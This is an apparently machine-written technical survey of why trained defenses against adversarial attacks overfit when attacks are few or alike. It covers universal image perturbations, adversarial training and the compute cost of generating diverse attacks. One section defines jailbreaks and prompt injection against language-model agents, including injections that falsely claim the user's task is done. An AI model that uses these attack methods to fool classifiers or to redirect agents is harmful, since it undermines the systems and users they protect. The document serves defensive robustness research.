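# Overfitting in trained adversarial defenses when attacks or data are scarce or too alike

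## Adversarial attacks, trained defenses and overfitting

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input altered or composed to make the model err. To train a defense, a developer shows the model, or a component attached to it, examples of attacked inputs with the correct outputs, and adjusts its parameters until it handles them. The defense overfits when it learns to stop the attacks it trained on but gains little against others. Researchers developed most of these ideas on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, and later applied them to language models.

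The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With a faint pattern added, it labeled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview, reprints the image and gives these percentages.

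The pattern is an adversarial perturbation: a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. The choosing matters, since the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's output is, with respect to every value in the image. For each value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

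$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. For the panda, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007 on the network's internal scale, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Changes this small can flip a label because they add up across all the inputs, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

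### Norm bounds

An attack is meaningful only if its perturbation is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform gray, which no classifier could label. Papers therefore state a norm bound, which limits the perturbation's size. They measure that size either by the largest entry (the l-infinity norm) or by the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the l2 norm).

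Pixel values run from 0 to 255. An l-infinity bound of 10 lets an attacker change each value by at most 10. An l2 bound of 2,000 limits the combined change across the whole image. On a 224-by-224 color image, an attacker can change every value by about 5, or move about 60 values from one end of the range to the other. These two bounds are the usual ones for the perturbations discussed below, and each is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. Some papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a bound. Mądry and colleagues use 0.3 for handwritten digits, which is nearly 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, and 8 out of 255 for small color photographs.

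### One image or most images

The panda's perturbation suits that one photograph. To attack another, the attacker has to go back to the network and compute a new one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single fixed pattern can do the job for most pictures. Write $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives image $x$. A vector $v$ is a universal perturbation if it satisfies two conditions:

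$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge r$$

The perturbation $v$ must stay within the norm bound $\xi$ and change the label of at least a share $r$ of natural images. The share of images whose label a perturbation changes is its fooling ratio. With an l-infinity bound of 10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached fooling ratios between 77.8% and 93.7% on six well-known networks, measured on 50,000 images not used to compute the perturbation. The fooling ratio differs slightly from an error rate because it counts every changed label, even on images the network had already misclassified.

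Universal perturbations are more practical for an attacker than image-specific ones. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) notes that an attacker can compute one in advance and insert it into a scene in real time, for instance as a printed sticker. Universal perturbations also make the problem of scarce attacks easy to see, because a defender can train a defense on a known number of them, such as 10, 25 or 2,000, and test it on a new one.

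### Adversarial training

The oldest trained defense, and still the reference point for the others, is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs together with the correct outputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

$S$ is the set of perturbations that the norm bound allows. The inner maximization is an attack that finds, for each training image, the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that makes the current model's loss as large as possible. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the developer adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of those worst-case losses instead of the average loss on clean images. In practice, the training program attacks a batch of images, updates the model on the attacked versions, and then attacks the updated model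 with the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent as the attack. It takes several small gradient steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one large one, and after each step it pulls the result back inside the norm bound. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 within a bound of 8, so each update of the model required seven gradient computations for the attack. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on attacked inputs, was 45.8% under a stronger, 20-step attack. A network trained on clean images alone reached 95.2% on clean test images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

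If the inner maximum in the formula is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on that image. But nobody computes this maximum exactly. Training instead uses the attacks that the developer can find or has the resources to run. If these come from a fixed collection, training does not directly reduce the loss on perturbations outside it. The model may still resist one of these perturbations because it resembles those in the collection, but this is not guaranteed.

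### Retraining, added modules and detectors

Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training changes every parameter of the model, which takes a lot of computation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks and defenses, that it also usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Retraining is awkward, too, for a company that has already deployed its model.

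A developer can leave the model unchanged and train a small added module instead. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a "perturbation rectifying network" in front of the classifier. It converts each image, attacked or clean, into a version that the frozen classifier should label as it would have labeled the clean original. Borkar and colleagues placed their modules inside the classifier, in at most six of its layers. They ranked the filters in each of these layers by how much a perturbation can disturb their output, and trained a short stack of layers to repair the output of the half most easily disturbed. These modules have up to 90% fewer parameters than the classifier, which they expect to reduce the risk of overfitting.

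A detector only decides whether an input is an attack. The designer chooses whether the system then rejects the input or sends it elsewhere. Akhtar and colleagues combined a detector with their rectification module. The detector examines the difference between the image before and after rectification, and the classifier receives the rectified version only if the detector finds an attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting attacks is as hard as classifying them correctly, along with a study in which attacks evaded ten published detectors. A shortage of attacks affects detectors too, because they learn what an attack looks like from samples, just as retrained models and added modules do.

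### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks on language models are mostly text. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from the user's task. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use *direct* prompt injection for the kind that comes from the user.) The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a mailbox or a database.

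He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, distinguish jailbreaks from injections by who controls the input, which changes what a defense has to learn. The user writes a jailbreak, so the model can simply refuse. In an injection, the attacker is a third party, so the agent must ignore the planted instruction while still using the material around it to finish the user's task. Halting at anything suspicious would stop the attack but leave that task unfinished.

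The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which an attack achieves its goal. He and colleagues count the attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. Developers red-team their own model, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and then train it on the attacks they find.

Unlike images, text has no pixel values to limit, so these attacks have no norm bound and no clearly defined set $S$ to search. It is also harder to say when two attacks differ. Two injections may share almost no words and still work the same way, for instance by claiming that the user's task is already complete. An attack's technique is the way it works, as distinct from its wording. The coverage of a set of attacks is the number of distinct techniques in it.

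### Overfitting and three shortages

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues saw mild overfitting when they enlarged a handwritten-digit network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and trained it on clean images. The larger network used its extra capacity to fit peculiarities of the training set, and its test error was 1.14%, compared with 0.94% for the smaller network.

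A trained defense must generalize to both new inputs and new attacks, and it can do well on one and badly on the other. Testing it on new photographs with the perturbations it was trained on only checks whether it generalizes to new inputs. To check whether it generalizes to new attacks, the developer needs to reserve some attacks only for testing.

Overfitting in defenses has three sources, which need largely different remedies. The most direct is a set of training attacks that is too small or too uniform. Borkar and colleagues warn of this for universal perturbations, because generating a hundred or more diverse ones with existing attack algorithms can take a prohibitive amount of computation. With language models, the number of attacks is seldom the problem, since an automated generator can produce thousands of successful injections. But the generator tends toward mode collapse, repeating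 a few techniques that already succeed, and He and colleagues found that the additional successes then did not improve the defense.

A defense can also overfit when attacks are plentiful but weak. Running a multi-step attack on every training image is slow, so defenders may use the faster one-step fast gradient sign method, which still gives every image its own new perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way under a large norm bound fitted the one-step perturbations and had no robustness to multi-step ones. They attributed this to the very restricted set of perturbations that the one-step method produces. When a model trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones, the failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

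Adversarial training can also overfit when clean images are scarce. Even if the attack is strong and produces new perturbations at every step, the model keeps training on altered versions of the same images. Its robust accuracy then falls on test data while still rising on the training data, which is called robust overfitting. Generating more perturbations of the same images does not make up for the shortage.

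### Restoration accuracy

Work on universal perturbations often reports a score that is easy to misread. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it, and Borkar and colleagues call it restoration accuracy:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on a half-clean, half-attacked test set}}{\text{accuracy of the undefended model on clean images}}$$

The test set mixes clean and attacked images because a module that repairs attacked images may spoil clean ones, which a test on attacked images alone would miss. Akhtar and colleagues found that their module lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 1–2% in some cases.

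The clean half, however, gives every model a head start. With no defense in place, a network with accuracy $c$ on clean images and $a$ on attacked ones scores

$$R = \frac{(c + a)/2}{c} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{2c}$$

which cannot fall below 0.5 even if the attack succeeds on every image. CaffeNet, an older classifier that Borkar and colleagues tested, labels 56.4% of clean images correctly and 10.9% of attacked ones. The average is 33.65%, and dividing by 56.4% gives 0.60. The attack has wiped out four fifths of the network's accuracy, and the score still looks like a pass mark. Across five undefended networks Borkar and colleagues report values from 0.596 to 0.691 for the same type of attack, and a weaker universal attack left CaffeNet at 0.815.

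Restoration accuracy should therefore be reported alongside the undefended score. On CaffeNet, the module of Borkar and colleagues raised restoration accuracy from 0.596 to 0.976, recovering about 94% of the accuracy lost to the attack. In the same comparison, JPEG compression of the input, a defense that takes little compute and no training, scored 0.554, which is worse than the undefended network.

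## Why a defense trained on a few attacks overfits

A simple linear defense shows how little a small set of attacks may teach. Suppose a developer has 25 universal perturbations for a classifier of 224-by-224 color images, and trains a module in front of the classifier to cancel them. Each image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and each perturbation is a direction in that space. The module can handle its training attacks perfectly by removing whatever part of an input lies along those directions:

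$$D(x) = x - \sum_{i=1}^{25} (u_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

The vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{25}$ have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and span the same 25-dimensional space as the perturbations. If an attacker adds one of the 25 perturbations to an image, the module removes it, and the classifier receives what it would have received for the clean image. The defense would therefore get a perfect score in a test on new photographs with the old perturbations.

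Now the attacker adds a new perturbation $v$ that points in a random direction. The module removes only the part of $v$ that lies in its 25 dimensions. On average, a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions, so the expected share removed is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|v - D(v)\|_2^2}{\|v\|_2^2}\right] = \frac{25}{150{,}528} \approx 0.017\%$$

The perturbation gets less than 0.01% shorter and reaches the classifier almost intact. This result depends little on the random draw. By a lemma used in the proofs of *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), at least nine in ten random directions would lose between a third of this share and twice this share. Each additional training attack of this kind would help very little. With 2,000 independent directions the module would remove 1.3%, and it would need 75,264 to remove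 half.

Real defenses are nonlinear and can learn something more general than a list of directions, but the training loss does not require it. A module that has memorized 25 patterns gets the same score on them as one that has learned what universal perturbations have in common.

### Why a small set can still help

To explain how universal perturbations differ from random directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) looked for structure in CaffeNet's decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that moves the image to the nearest boundary. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation at that point. They scaled the vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns extend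 along each of a series of perpendicular directions. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random columns decline slowly, which means that a small number of directions accounts for most of CaffeNet's vectors.

They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of the images they had not used to find the space. A random vector of the same length from the whole image space fooled it on 10%, and a universal perturbation from their algorithm, which searches for the best direction, fooled it on 85%.

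In the linear example, if the 25 training attacks and the new attack were all random directions in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the module would remove 25% of the new attack's squared length on average. With 100 independent training attacks from that subspace, it would remove all of it. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, because the singular values shrink gradually and don't give the subspace an exact dimension.

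The 2017 analysis gave a better description of the subspace. Near most images the decision boundary is almost flat in most directions, but in a few it curves around the image, so that a short step crosses it. Different images share these curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated them for LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, by averaging the boundary's curvature near 100 training images. Random vectors from the most curved subspace fooled nearly 85% of validation images, while random noise would have to be five times as long to fool most of them. The 2016 algorithm does about as well but needs at least 2,000 images. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of adversarial robustness, most of the squared length of universal perturbations lies in this shared subspace.

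A few dozen universal perturbations cover much more of the relevant space than 25 random vectors would, but they still leave a lot of it uncovered. According to the 2017 analysis, a network can become robust to some directions in the subspace while others continue to yield universal perturbations.

Developers often check that their perturbations differ by computing normalized inner products, which are 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed them for five GoogLeNet perturbations, found none above 0.1, and called the perturbations diverse. However, two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.003, so perturbations that stay below 0.1 can still share a good deal of structure. If every pair among 26 perturbations had an inner product of 0.1, the linear module trained on 25 of them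 would remove about 7% of the last one, over 400 times the share it would remove of a random direction.

Akhtar and colleagues provide the best evidence that a small set of perturbations can be enough for some purposes. They trained their Perturbation Rectifying Network on 20 computed perturbations, extended to 250 by mixing, and tested it on five others. No two of the computed perturbations had an inner product above 0.15. Restoration accuracy under an l-infinity bound of 10 was 0.936 for CaffeNet, 0.903 for VGG-F (a network of similar design) and 0.956 for GoogLeNet, so the rectifying network had evidently done more than memorize the 20 perturbations.

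But all 25 perturbations for a given network came from the same algorithm and the same 10,000 images. Scores fell when the test perturbations came from a different network. The module trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations scored 0.741 on VGG-F's and 0.693 on CaffeNet's. The drop was smaller between VGG-F and CaffeNet, with scores of 0.857 and 0.869.

Finding and cancelling the whole shared subspace does not work well as a defense, because the network uses the same directions to classify ordinary images (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*). When Jetley, Lord and Torr kept only the part of each image that lay along the most curved directions, the network often needed relatively few of them to reach most of its usual accuracy. The flattest directions contributed very little. Deleting the vulnerable directions therefore also deletes information the classifier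 needs.

Jetley and colleagues illustrated this with AlexNet, another older classifier, by shrinking images from 227 to 200 pixels on a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy on clean images fell from 57.75% to 55.8%, and the fooling ratio of image-specific perturbations, computed for the network without resizing, fell from 100% to about 33%. But when they doubled the length of the perturbations, the fooling ratio rose to 77%. At ten times the original length, which is only about 2% of the length of an average image, it was almost 98%. These experiments used undefended networks, and robust training may change which directions matter. Still, they suggest that a good defense has to separate the perturbation from image content that lies along the same directions, which is harder to learn from a few examples than deleting those directions.

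### Retraining on a fixed pool

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F against universal perturbations by training it on ten of them. They trained the network for five more epochs, or passes through the training images, and each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations, picked at random. They then ran their attack again on the retrained network, with the same l-infinity bound of 10.

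After retraining, a new perturbation fooled the network on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before. The second round used ten more perturbations, computed for the retrained network, and another five epochs of training. A new perturbation then fooled the network on 80.0% of images, and further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%.

To limit overfitting, they had kept only the direction of each perturbation fixed during training and scaled it for each image to the smallest size that changed the label. They observed less overfitting than when they added the perturbation at a fixed size. The error rate on clean images still rose a little, which they thought might be slight overfitting to the perturbed data.

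Memorization probably explains only part of the result. The attack ran against the retrained network, so it could find weaknesses that remained or had appeared during retraining. A perturbation computed for the original network might have fooled it less often. Whatever the cause, if the network were deployed, anyone who could run the algorithm again could still fool it on three images in four.

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suggest that a model trained on a collection of perturbations prepared in advance probably overfits because the perturbations do not change during training. A model trained on a fixed pool of ten sees the same patterns thousands of times and, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, is not penalized for finding a solution that works only for them.

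They also reran the experiment on CIFAR-10, with ten perturbations per pool and five rounds of five epochs. At the same clean accuracy, ordinary adversarial training made networks more robust to universal perturbations than training on the pool did, even against the algorithm that had produced the pool. In one configuration, it raised the perturbation size needed to make the network misclassify 75% of images from 14.9 to 28.1, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 92.16%. This supports their explanation but does not rule out others, since the adversarially trained networks trained for 65 epochs and saw image-specific perturbations instead of universal ones.

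The pool of perturbations can also grow during training. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) periodically computed a new perturbation against the current classifier and added it to the pool, keeping the old ones. They tested each classifier on the latest perturbation before training it on that perturbation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy under attack almost matched clean accuracy at a bound of 8. This is much better than the results with a fixed pool, although the networks and data were different.

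Pérolat and colleagues found that adversarial training gave no robustness to universal perturbations on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 16. They suggested that this was because the bound was unusually large. Mummadi and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training beat both the growing pool and the fixed one when the attack used projected gradient descent.

### Two defenses trained on the same kind of attack

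Borkar and colleagues compared their defense, feature regeneration, with the Perturbation Rectifying Network. Both were trained on perturbations from the 2016 algorithm with an l-infinity bound of 10. The comparison also includes pixel deflection, which does not train on attacks. It moves some pixels at random and then smooths the image. The scores below are restoration accuracies for CaffeNet as the attacker raises the bound.

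| Defense | Bound 10 | Bound 15 | Bound 20 | Bound 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.596 | 0.543 | 0.525 | 0.519 |
| Perturbation Rectifying Network | 0.936 | 0.603 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Perturbation Rectifying Network with detector | 0.952 | 0.604 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Pixel deflection | 0.873 | 0.616 | 0.549 | 0.524 |
| Feature regeneration | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.896 | 0.854 |

The Perturbation Rectifying Network recovers about 84% of the accuracy lost to the attack at the perturbation bound used in training, but only 13% at a bound of 15 and almost nothing at 25. Feature regeneration still recovers about 90% at 15 and 70% at 25, where people can see the perturbation.

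Some of the drop occurs because a stronger attack is harder to undo. Pixel deflection also falls, from 0.873 to 0.616, even though it is not trained on attacks and so cannot overfit to them.

The results for unfamiliar attack algorithms are more informative. For CaffeNet, Borkar and colleagues used Fast Feature Fool (FFF), which needs no images; NAG, which trains a neural network to generate perturbations; and Singular Fool, which builds them from singular vectors. For ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier, they used GAP, another generator network; G-UAP, which needs no training data; and sPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that works on many images together. Three of the competing defenses had public models only for ResNet-152.

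| Defense | FFF (CaffeNet) | NAG (CaffeNet) | Singular Fool (CaffeNet) | GAP (ResNet-152) | G-UAP (ResNet-152) | sPGD (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.726 | 0.671 |
| Perturbation Rectifying Network | 0.729 | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| Pixel deflection | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.871 | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.890 |
| High-level guided denoiser | – | – | – | 0.663 | 0.782 | 0.932 |
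| Adversarial training | – | – | – | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Feature denoising | – | – | – | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| Feature regeneration | 0.941 | 0.840 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.976 |

Against NAG, the Perturbation Rectifying Network scores 0.660, slightly below the undefended network's 0.670. Against Singular Fool, it scores 0.732, well below the undefended network's 0.815. On CaffeNet, pixel deflection scores lower than the Perturbation Rectifying Network on the familiar attack but higher on all three new ones, which strongly suggests that the Perturbation Rectifying Network overfits to the familiar attack.

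The pattern is weaker on ResNet-152. The Perturbation Rectifying Network scores 0.834 on the kind of attack it trained on, slightly below pixel deflection's 0.845, and falls only to 0.823 against sPGD. Adversarial training varies even less, scoring between 0.775 and 0.778 on these three attacks and on the 2016 algorithm. It trains on perturbations that keep changing, as the explanation by Mummadi and colleagues implies a defense should. Its scores are probably modest because it loses accuracy on clean images, which make up half the test set.

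Feature regeneration has the highest score in every column, perhaps partly because of its training data. It was trained on 2,000 perturbations and the whole ImageNet training set, while the Perturbation Rectifying Network was trained on 250 perturbations and 40,000 images. But the 2,000 perturbations are combinations of 25 computed ones and the 250 are combinations of 20, so the two sets span at most 25 and 20 dimensions. This small difference may not explain the 0.35 gap in scores at a bound of 15.

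The design offers a more plausible explanation. The Perturbation Rectifying Network learns what to repair from its training perturbations. Feature regeneration begins with a fact about the classifier that holds for every perturbation. If $W_m$ contains the weights of filter $m$ in a layer, $r$ is a perturbation of that layer's input and $e_m$ is the resulting change in the filter's output, then

$$\|e_m\|_\infty \le \|W_m\|_1 \, \|r\|_p$$

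A perturbation can change a filter's output by at most the sum of the filter's absolute weights times the perturbation's size. Borkar and colleagues can therefore pick out the most vulnerable filters from their weights, without looking at any attack. In a test on 1,000 images, a universal perturbation cut CaffeNet's accuracy from 58% to 10%. Removing its effect from the most vulnerable half of the first layer's filters brought accuracy back to 56%. The added modules still have to learn from training attacks how to repair the filters' outputs, but the bound determines which filters they repair.

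Two defenses that learned from about the same number of computed attacks generalized very differently. No experiment here trains both designs on identical data, so it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from design. Even so, a developer whose defense overfits could consider changing its design as well as collecting more attacks.

### Symptoms of overfitting

The easiest check is to raise the attack strength slightly. A defense trained at a bound of 10 should also be tested at 12 or 15, alongside the undefended model and a defense that needs no training. Some decline is normal, but a drop to near the undefended score, as with the Perturbation Rectifying Network at 15, means that the defense depends on the exact strength it was trained on, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

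A new attack algorithm at the strength used in training is a better test of whether the defense has overfit to one algorithm. The clearest warning is a score below the undefended model's, because the defense is then damaging images the classifier would have handled better alone. If an untrained defense does worse than the trained one on the familiar attack but better on several unfamiliar ones, the training attacks were probably too alike.

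Finally, the developer should rerun the original attack algorithm with new random choices and compare the defense's scores on the new and training perturbations, using the same images. A Good score on the training perturbations but a poor one on the new ones indicates overfitting. If both scores are poor, the defense never learned its task and needs a different remedy. On VGG-16, another common image classifier, the Perturbation Rectifying Network scored 0.690 on new perturbations of the same type and strength as those in training, compared with 0.681 for no defense. Its score on the training perturbations would be needed to determine which problem it had. A stricter test computes the new attacks against the defended model, as in the VGG-F experiment, where the fooling ratio was still 76.2%.

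## What hundreds of diverse perturbations cost

The obvious remedy for a defense that overfits to a few perturbations is to train it on more. Borkar et al. and Akhtar et al. both generated their training perturbations with the algorithm Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. published in 2016, so its running time limited how many they could compute.

### The 2016 algorithm

The algorithm starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through a set of images one at a time:

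1. Add $v$ to the image. If the classifier's label changes, go on to the next image.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra push that changes it.
3. Add this push to $v$. If the result is outside the norm bound, replace it with the nearest vector inside.
4. After each pass over the images, measure the fooling ratio on them. Stop if it exceeds the target, and otherwise start another pass.

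For image $x_i$, the push in step 2 is

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \ne \hat{k}(x_i)$$

Under an l-infinity bound of 10, step 3 clips every entry to the range −10 to 10. Under an l2 bound of 2,000, it scales the whole vector down to that length.

Each push is computed for one image and can undo the effect of $v$ on others, so the algorithm usually needs several passes, and progress can be erratic. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, ran it on 24 texture classifiers. The fooling ratio fluctuated so much that they kept the best result from up to 20 passes.

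Most of the work is in step 2. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already devised an attack on single images that finds the push approximately. It treats the network's outputs as linear near the current image. Let $f_\ell$ be the output for class $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ the current label. The distance to the boundary with class $\ell$, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes it, is then

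$$\frac{|f_\ell(x) - f_{\ell_0}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_\ell(x) - \nabla f_{\ell_0}(x)\|_2}$$

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries. The real boundary is curved, so the label may not change, and the attack repeats the step from each new point until the label changes. Every step needs a gradient for each class in the comparison.

### Counting the gradient steps

The cost of a set of perturbations is at most

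$$\text{perturbations} \times \text{passes} \times \text{images} \times \text{gradient steps per image}$$

Computing 100 perturbations from 10,000 images, with five passes per perturbation and three gradient steps per image in each pass, would take 100 × 5 × 10,000 × 3 = 15 million gradient steps. If each step compares ten classes, that requires 150 million gradients. Training a classifier from scratch on ImageNet takes about 115 million, assuming 90 passes over 1.28 million images. The true number for the perturbations is lower, because the algorithm skips images that $v$ already fools. If it skips half the images on average, 75 million gradients remain.

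The algorithm also makes poor use of a graphics card. Ordinary training processes a large batch of images at once, but here $v$ changes after each push, so the program must finish one image before starting the next.

### Measured running times

*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) introduced an attack that needs no images and compared its speed with the 2016 algorithm's on one Titan X graphics card. The 2016 algorithm used 10,000 images. The last column multiplies the 2016 algorithm's time by 100.

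| Network | Fast Feature Fool, one perturbation | 2016 algorithm, one perturbation | 2016 algorithm, 100 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 69 seconds | 3,507 seconds | 4.1 days |
| CaffeNet | 54 seconds | 3,947 seconds | 4.6 days |
| GoogLeNet | 128 seconds | 13,781 seconds | 16 days |

### Why diversity adds to the bill

These times hold only if the developer can use every perturbation. Akhtar and colleagues required a fooling ratio of at least 0.8, and a normalized inner product of at most 0.15 between any two perturbations of the same type. A developer can check either condition only after generating the perturbation, so rejected ones add to the total time.

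The first condition alone is hard to meet for some networks. Under an l-infinity bound of 10, the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled the networks on 78.5% and 77.8% of the images used to compute them. Akhtar and colleagues chose CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet because they could feasibly generate enough perturbations for these networks.

The second condition gets harder to meet as the set grows, since each new perturbation has to differ from all the earlier ones. Suppose that any two perturbations have a 1% chance of being too alike, independently of the rest. A new perturbation then passes with probability $0.99^k$ if the set already contains $k$, and the expected number of runs needed for a set of $n$ is

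$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{0.99^{k}}$$

A set of 25 perturbations takes about 28 runs, a set of 100 about 171, and a set of 300 about 1,920. The average number of runs per usable perturbation rises from 1.1 in the smallest set to 6.4 in the largest.

It is uncertain how often a new perturbation would be too similar to an earlier one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got their five dissimilar GoogLeNet perturbations just by shuffling the images differently, which suggests that this is rare. But universal perturbations share a limited set of directions. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random directions have an inner product above 0.15 about 7% of the time. At that rate, the hundredth perturbation would be dissimilar enough from all 99 earlier ones in about one run in a thousand.

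### Does the limit of 100 still hold?

Akhtar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that generating a large number of perturbations with this algorithm, "e.g. > 100", was computationally infeasible. They computed 25 perturbations for each combination of three networks and two norm bounds. At the speeds in the table, these 150 perturbations would take about 12 days on one card, assuming that both norm bounds take equally long and every run succeeds. Computing 100 for each combination would take 49 days. That was a long time for a group that thanked Nvidia for donating a Titan Xp. A laboratory with 50 such cards could have finished in about a day, since the runs are independent.

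Attacks have also become faster. *Fast-UAP* (2019) favors pushes in a direction similar to that of the current perturbation. It took about 1,500 seconds to reach a 60% fooling ratio on DenseNet-121, a deeper classifier, compared with 5,100 for the 2016 algorithm. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports roughly 60% after about a minute on a single Tesla K80 card. Neither result meets the 0.8 threshold, so these times understate the time needed to build a set like Akhtar and colleagues'.

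*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes DeepFool as one of the slower attacks and finds that simpler methods, which update the perturbation directly with the gradient of the loss, can perform better. Deng and Karam's results on 24 texture classifiers are consistent with this. The 2016 algorithm reached a fooling ratio of 80% only twice, while sPGD, which updates the perturbation on batches of 32 images, did so 15 times. A stronger attack therefore needs fewer runs to produce the same number of perturbations that reach the threshold.

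A direct method needs one gradient per image in each pass, and a GPU can process the images in batches. With 10,000 images and ten passes, one perturbation requires 100,000 gradients, a fifteenth as many as in the earlier example. If a modern GPU computes 1,000 gradients per second, 100 perturbations take under three hours.

Actual programs can be much slower than this estimate. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports 3,789 seconds for a gradient-based attack, about as long as the 2016 algorithm took on CaffeNet. At that speed, 100 perturbations would take 4.4 days on one card and 13 hours on eight.

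For image classifiers of this size, 100 perturbations is therefore no longer a practical limit. Computing time can still be a problem for much larger models, or when a developer recomputes the whole set after every round of retraining. Meeting a strict diversity requirement may also remain slow, because a faster attack doesn't help if its runs keep producing similar perturbations. Akhtar and colleagues avoided most of the computation by combining the perturbations they had computed to make synthetic ones.

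### How few images are enough

Using fewer images reduces the computation in each pass, but the perturbation can itself overfit to those images and fail on new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found little overfitting with 10,000 images. For all six networks and both norm bounds, the fooling ratio on new images was within 2.4 percentage points of the ratio on the images used to compute the perturbation.

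With 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, their perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images, though this was well below the 78.9% they got with 10,000. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), the same algorithm reached only 56% with 1,000 images, short of its 80% target. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* reports that the algorithm's fooling rate was roughly 20% with 128 images.

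Other attacks need far fewer images. On ResNet-50, *Fast-UAP* needed about 2,500 images to reach a fooling ratio of 60%, while the 2016 algorithm needed 6,500. The singular-vector attack reached 60% with 32 images.

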